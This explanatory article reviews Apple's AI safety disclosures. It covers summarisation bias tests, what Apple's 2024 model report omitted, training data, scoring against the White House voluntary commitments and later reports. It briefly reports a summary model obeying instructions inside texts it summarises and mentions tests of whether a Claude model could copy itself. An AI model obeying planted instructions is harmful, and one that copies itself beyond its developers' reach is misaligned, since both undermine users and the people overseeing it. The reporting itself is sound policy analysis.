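When summarising another 900 ambiguous texts, the model invented a link between a person and a trait or event 15 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of those links matched a stereotype. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and said that one had tested positive without saying which. The summary said it was the gay client. Google's Gemma3-1B, with a third as many parameters, made such errors in only 6 per cent of the same cases, so small size alone doesn't explain them.

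AppleInsider points out that the researchers made these texts ambiguous on purpose and used developer tools. The rates therefore don't show how often ordinary messages produce such errors. The tools may not use the adapter that writes notification summaries, so the released feature could do better or worse.

Apple's 2024 grading method could have caught the invented links, because its definition of groundedness covers unsupported inferences, but only if graders had reviewed summaries of ambiguous texts. Graders would have been less likely to notice that summaries mention some ethnicities more often than others. A summary that omits the word "white" may be accurate, and the pattern appears only when someone compares summaries of stories that differ only in the person's ethnicity.

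## What did Apple disclose, what did it leave out, and how was the report received?

Apple disclosed much more about how it built the models than about how it judged them safe. It published the learning rates, the batch size and even a constant of 10⁻³⁰ that keeps the training arithmetic stable, but not what counts as a violation in the harmfulness test. News coverage in 2024 dealt mostly with Google's chips and the training data. Researchers later ranked Apple last when they compared its public record on AI safety with those of 15 other companies.

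### An inventory

| Subject | What Apple published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | AFM-on-device's dimensions and parameter count | AFM-server's parameter count |
| Training data | Types of source, filtering steps, token totals | The share from each source, the names of licensors and public datasets |
| Training method | Stages, chip counts, learning rates, formulas for the reward model's losses | The length of the training runs |
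| Safety rules | The number of categories and five of their names | The other seven names, all definitions, the policy for each feature |
| Red teaming | The basic task for human testers | The number of attacks, the success rate, the faults found |
| Harmfulness test | Overall scores for 12 models | The prompts, results by subject or severity |
| Guardrails | Their place before and after the model | Their design and error rates |
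| Release decisions | A statement that red teaming can affect them | Any threshold a feature must meet |

Some of these omissions have good reasons. If Apple released its test prompts, developers could train models on them and the test would lose its value. A list of successful attacks would help attackers. Neither reason applies to the names of seven categories, the number of attacks, or the guardrails' error rates.

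Apple came close to revealing AFM-server's size. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, it trained the model on 8,192 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which ran at about 52 per cent of their maximum speed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

parameters ≈ (chips × maximum speed × 0.52 × training time) / (6 × tokens)

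Each chip can perform up to 275 trillion operations a second, and the main training run covered 6.3 trillion tokens. The estimated size of the model therefore rises by about 2.7 billion parameters for each day of training. Apple doesn't say how long the run took, but 20 days would imply a model of roughly 54 billion parameters, and 40 days roughly 107 billion.

Apple was more candid about its tests in the web post than in the full report. The report's sections on the same tests leave out Apple's admission that its safety benchmark has limits, its warning about lost details in summaries, the number of summaries it tested, and the result for adversarial examples. Apple does acknowledge in those sections that AI graders, such as the GPT-4 model it used to grade writing, can be biased by an answer's length.

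### Dangerous capabilities

The report contains no test of whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It also has no safety test of the models acting on their own, for example by operating other software. Some developers were already publishing such tests, including Anthropic, which had reported results on cybersecurity risks and on whether its Claude 3.5 model could copy itself.

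Apple arguably needed less testing of this kind. AFM-on-device is a small model, and graders preferred GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B to AFM-server on general prompts. Anyone could download Llama-3-70B and run it without Apple's guardrails, so a person looking for dangerous help had little reason to choose Apple's models. The features were also narrow. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, Apple's server model had no general chat interface like ChatGPT's, and other companies' apps could not send it requests. Apple argues that clearly defining a feature's purpose makes gaps in its safety easier to find.

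The argument is weaker for AFM-server than for AFM-on-device, because outsiders don't know how large AFM-server is and have few ways to test it. If AFM-server was too weak to give dangerous help, Apple could have shown this with a short test and published the result without revealing anything sensitive.

The argument that Apple's models were too weak to be dangerous is least convincing for actions inside apps. Apple tested both models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model chooses the right software tool and fills in the request correctly. AFM-server had the best overall accuracy, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Apple could not make that argument for this skill. Yet it reported no test of whether the model would make a harmful request. A model that operates apps can cause harm without expert knowledge, for instance by sending a private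 message to the wrong person.

Apple also expanded its models beyond narrow features. In 2025 it gave app developers direct access to the on-device model, and in 2026 it announced a server model for complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", meaning tasks in which a model takes a series of actions.

### Google's chips and the training data

Reuters and other news outlets focused on Apple's use of Google's chips, called TPUs, at a time when most AI companies relied on Nvidia's. Apple trained AFM-on-device on 2,048 TPU v5p chips, a newer type than those it used for AFM-server. The June web post had already mentioned TPUs along with graphics processors, but gave no numbers. The choice of chip affects cost and speed but does not directly affect safety.

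The other main subject was where the training text came from. Apple's web post lists licensed data first, then pages collected by its crawler, Applebot. But according to the full report, Apple licensed only "a limited amount" of data from publishers and added it only in the second and third stages of pre-training. Those stages covered 1.1 trillion of the 7.4 trillion tokens and also included web pages, code and mathematics, so licensed text must have made up well below 15 per cent of the total.

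Apple is more specific about its code and mathematical text. The code came from GitHub projects under eight named types of open licence. The mathematical text included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers from 20 websites and 14 billion tokens from forums, blogs, tutorials and seminars. Apple doesn't name the websites, and it describes the public datasets only as high-quality and licensed for training.

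This vagueness mattered in July 2024, during a dispute over Apple's use of a dataset containing YouTube subtitles to train OpenELM, a separate family of models that it had released for research. That use is not evidence that Apple trained the Apple Intelligence models on the same material, but outsiders can't check because Apple doesn't name the public datasets behind those models.

Critics also objected to the timing of Apple's opt-out for websites. Apple told publishers in June 2024 that they could keep their pages out of its AI training, in the same post that announced models it had already trained. Publishers who first learned of the option from that post could keep their pages out of later models only. The post refers to a control over how Apple uses a site's content, but the full report mentions only blocking the crawler through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they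 may visit. Publishers who want their pages in search results but not in training data need a control over use.

The safety section attracted less scrutiny. Some technology sites presented the violation rates as proof that Apple had the safest models, although the test measured compliance with Apple's own unpublished policy.

Later academic work examined other questions. Dittmar and colleagues argue that the lack of a public interface limits independent checks of Apple's benchmarks. They also gave a later server model moral dilemmas and questions about race, and its answers showed different biases from those of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. This finding doesn't show how safe the model is, because a different bias may be better or worse.

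### The White House commitments

On 26 July 2024, three days before the report came out, Apple agreed to a set of voluntary AI commitments that the White House had negotiated with other companies in 2023. The eight commitments covered subjects such as red teaming, security, the labelling of AI-generated content and public reporting. They carried no penalties, and the government set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

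In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. OpenAI met 25 indicators, or 83 per cent, and the companies met a little over half on average. Apple met four, or 13 per cent, and the next-lowest companies met 11 each.

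The full version of the paper breaks the scores down by commitment:

| Commitment | Indicators Apple met | Average score, all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 1 of 7 | 64% |
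| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |

Apple received four points, including two that every company received. Apple got one of those two for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the other for reporting what its models can do. It earned the third point for safety research, including a method for making model output less toxic, and the fourth for its privacy research and Private Cloud Compute.

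The researchers cite the July 2024 report as evidence on seven indicators, but they gave Apple a point on only one of them, for reporting capabilities. They gave no credit for internal red teaming because Apple doesn't say which areas of risk its testers covered. They judged that Apple's description of its external red teaming fell short of the detailed programme that the commitment calls for. They also gave neither Apple nor Amazon credit for adversarial testing, because both companies described their red-teaming methods without the results.

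Two of the other decisions look harsh. Wang and colleagues marked "Report safety evaluations" as unmet, although they write that Apple does report them, including results for adversarial prompts and harmful output. This may be a mistake, or they may have wanted tests of dangerous capabilities, which the commitment mentions. They also gave no credit for reporting limitations because, they said, Apple discussed only the general weaknesses of AI graders. But Apple also reported that AFM-on-device tends to obey instructions in a text it is supposed to summarise, which is a limitation of that model.

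The indicators on labelling widened the gap between Apple and some other companies. A company that made no sound or image models received all four points automatically. Apple, which made an image model, received none because it had said it would label generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it did.

Apple would still rank last without the four labelling indicators, with 4 points out of 26 compared with 7 for the next-lowest company. Adding the two disputed reporting points would raise its score to 6, which is still the lowest. Apple would overtake another company only if it also received both red-teaming points, and more generous marking would probably have raised other companies' scores too.

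Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had at least 15. It had presumably written most of the report before it signed, so the report is poor evidence of how Apple responded to the commitments.

The commitments also differed in scope between versions. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so it would probably have excluded Apple's. The September 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model, whichever version applied. They also note that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

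A company with a low score may still have acted on its commitments. Apple may have tested whether its models could help with weapons, or guarded the weights of AFM-server carefully, without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information. But that commitment accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, and a company that didn't publish the information those seven cover failed to do what it promised. Apple met one of the seven, or two or three with more generous marking, while Anthropic met them all.

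One of the seven is for reporting uses for which a model is unsuitable, and Apple was the only company that missed it. Simon quotes two documents in which Apple has since given such guidance. In a developer guide, Apple advises against using its on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. In its 2025 report, Apple says that year's on-device model was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge. Apple would probably earn the point today, because Amazon earned it with a similar statement that its models were not meant to give legal, medical or financial advice.

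### Safety in Apple's later documents

Apple's second *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* report, from July 2025, again has a section on responsible AI. The report covers a wider range of uses than the first, because Apple had begun to let other companies build on its on-device model. It also explains more about Apple's feature rules, its overrides list and disagreements among graders. These details make the process easier to understand, but they don't show how often it fails.

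Apple says much less about safety in its June 2026 post on the third generation of its models. After restating its four principles, it gives safety a short paragraph that mentions the safety taxonomy, safety training in several languages, guardrail models for particular languages and red teaming with the help of native speakers. It then says its latest models "show significant progress" in following its approach to responsible AI, but doesn't give a figure or explain how it measured this.

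The same post gives many figures on quality. Graders preferred the new main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 per cent of text prompts, and preferred the predecessor on 8.7 per cent. The new voices scored 4.15 out of 5 for quality, up from 3.87. Apple lists instruction following, truthfulness and presentation among the qualities its graders assessed, but does not list harmlessness.

The fairest comparison for the 2026 web post is Apple's 2024 web post, since technical reports are longer. The 2024 post included violation rates for Apple's models and their rivals, a preference test on safety prompts and an admission that the benchmark had limits. The 2026 post has none of these, although the models it describes can do more. The largest on-device model has 20 billion parameters, compared with about 3 billion in 2024. Apple also compares the new models only with its own earlier systems,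 so readers can't see how they compare with other companies' models.

Apple wrote that the models were still in development and promised a technical report with updated evaluations "later this summer". That report had probably not appeared by late October. In an article dated 25 October 2026, Simon wrote that Apple had published no model card (the standard summary of a model) for the 20-billion-parameter model, and he relied on the June post to describe the model's design.
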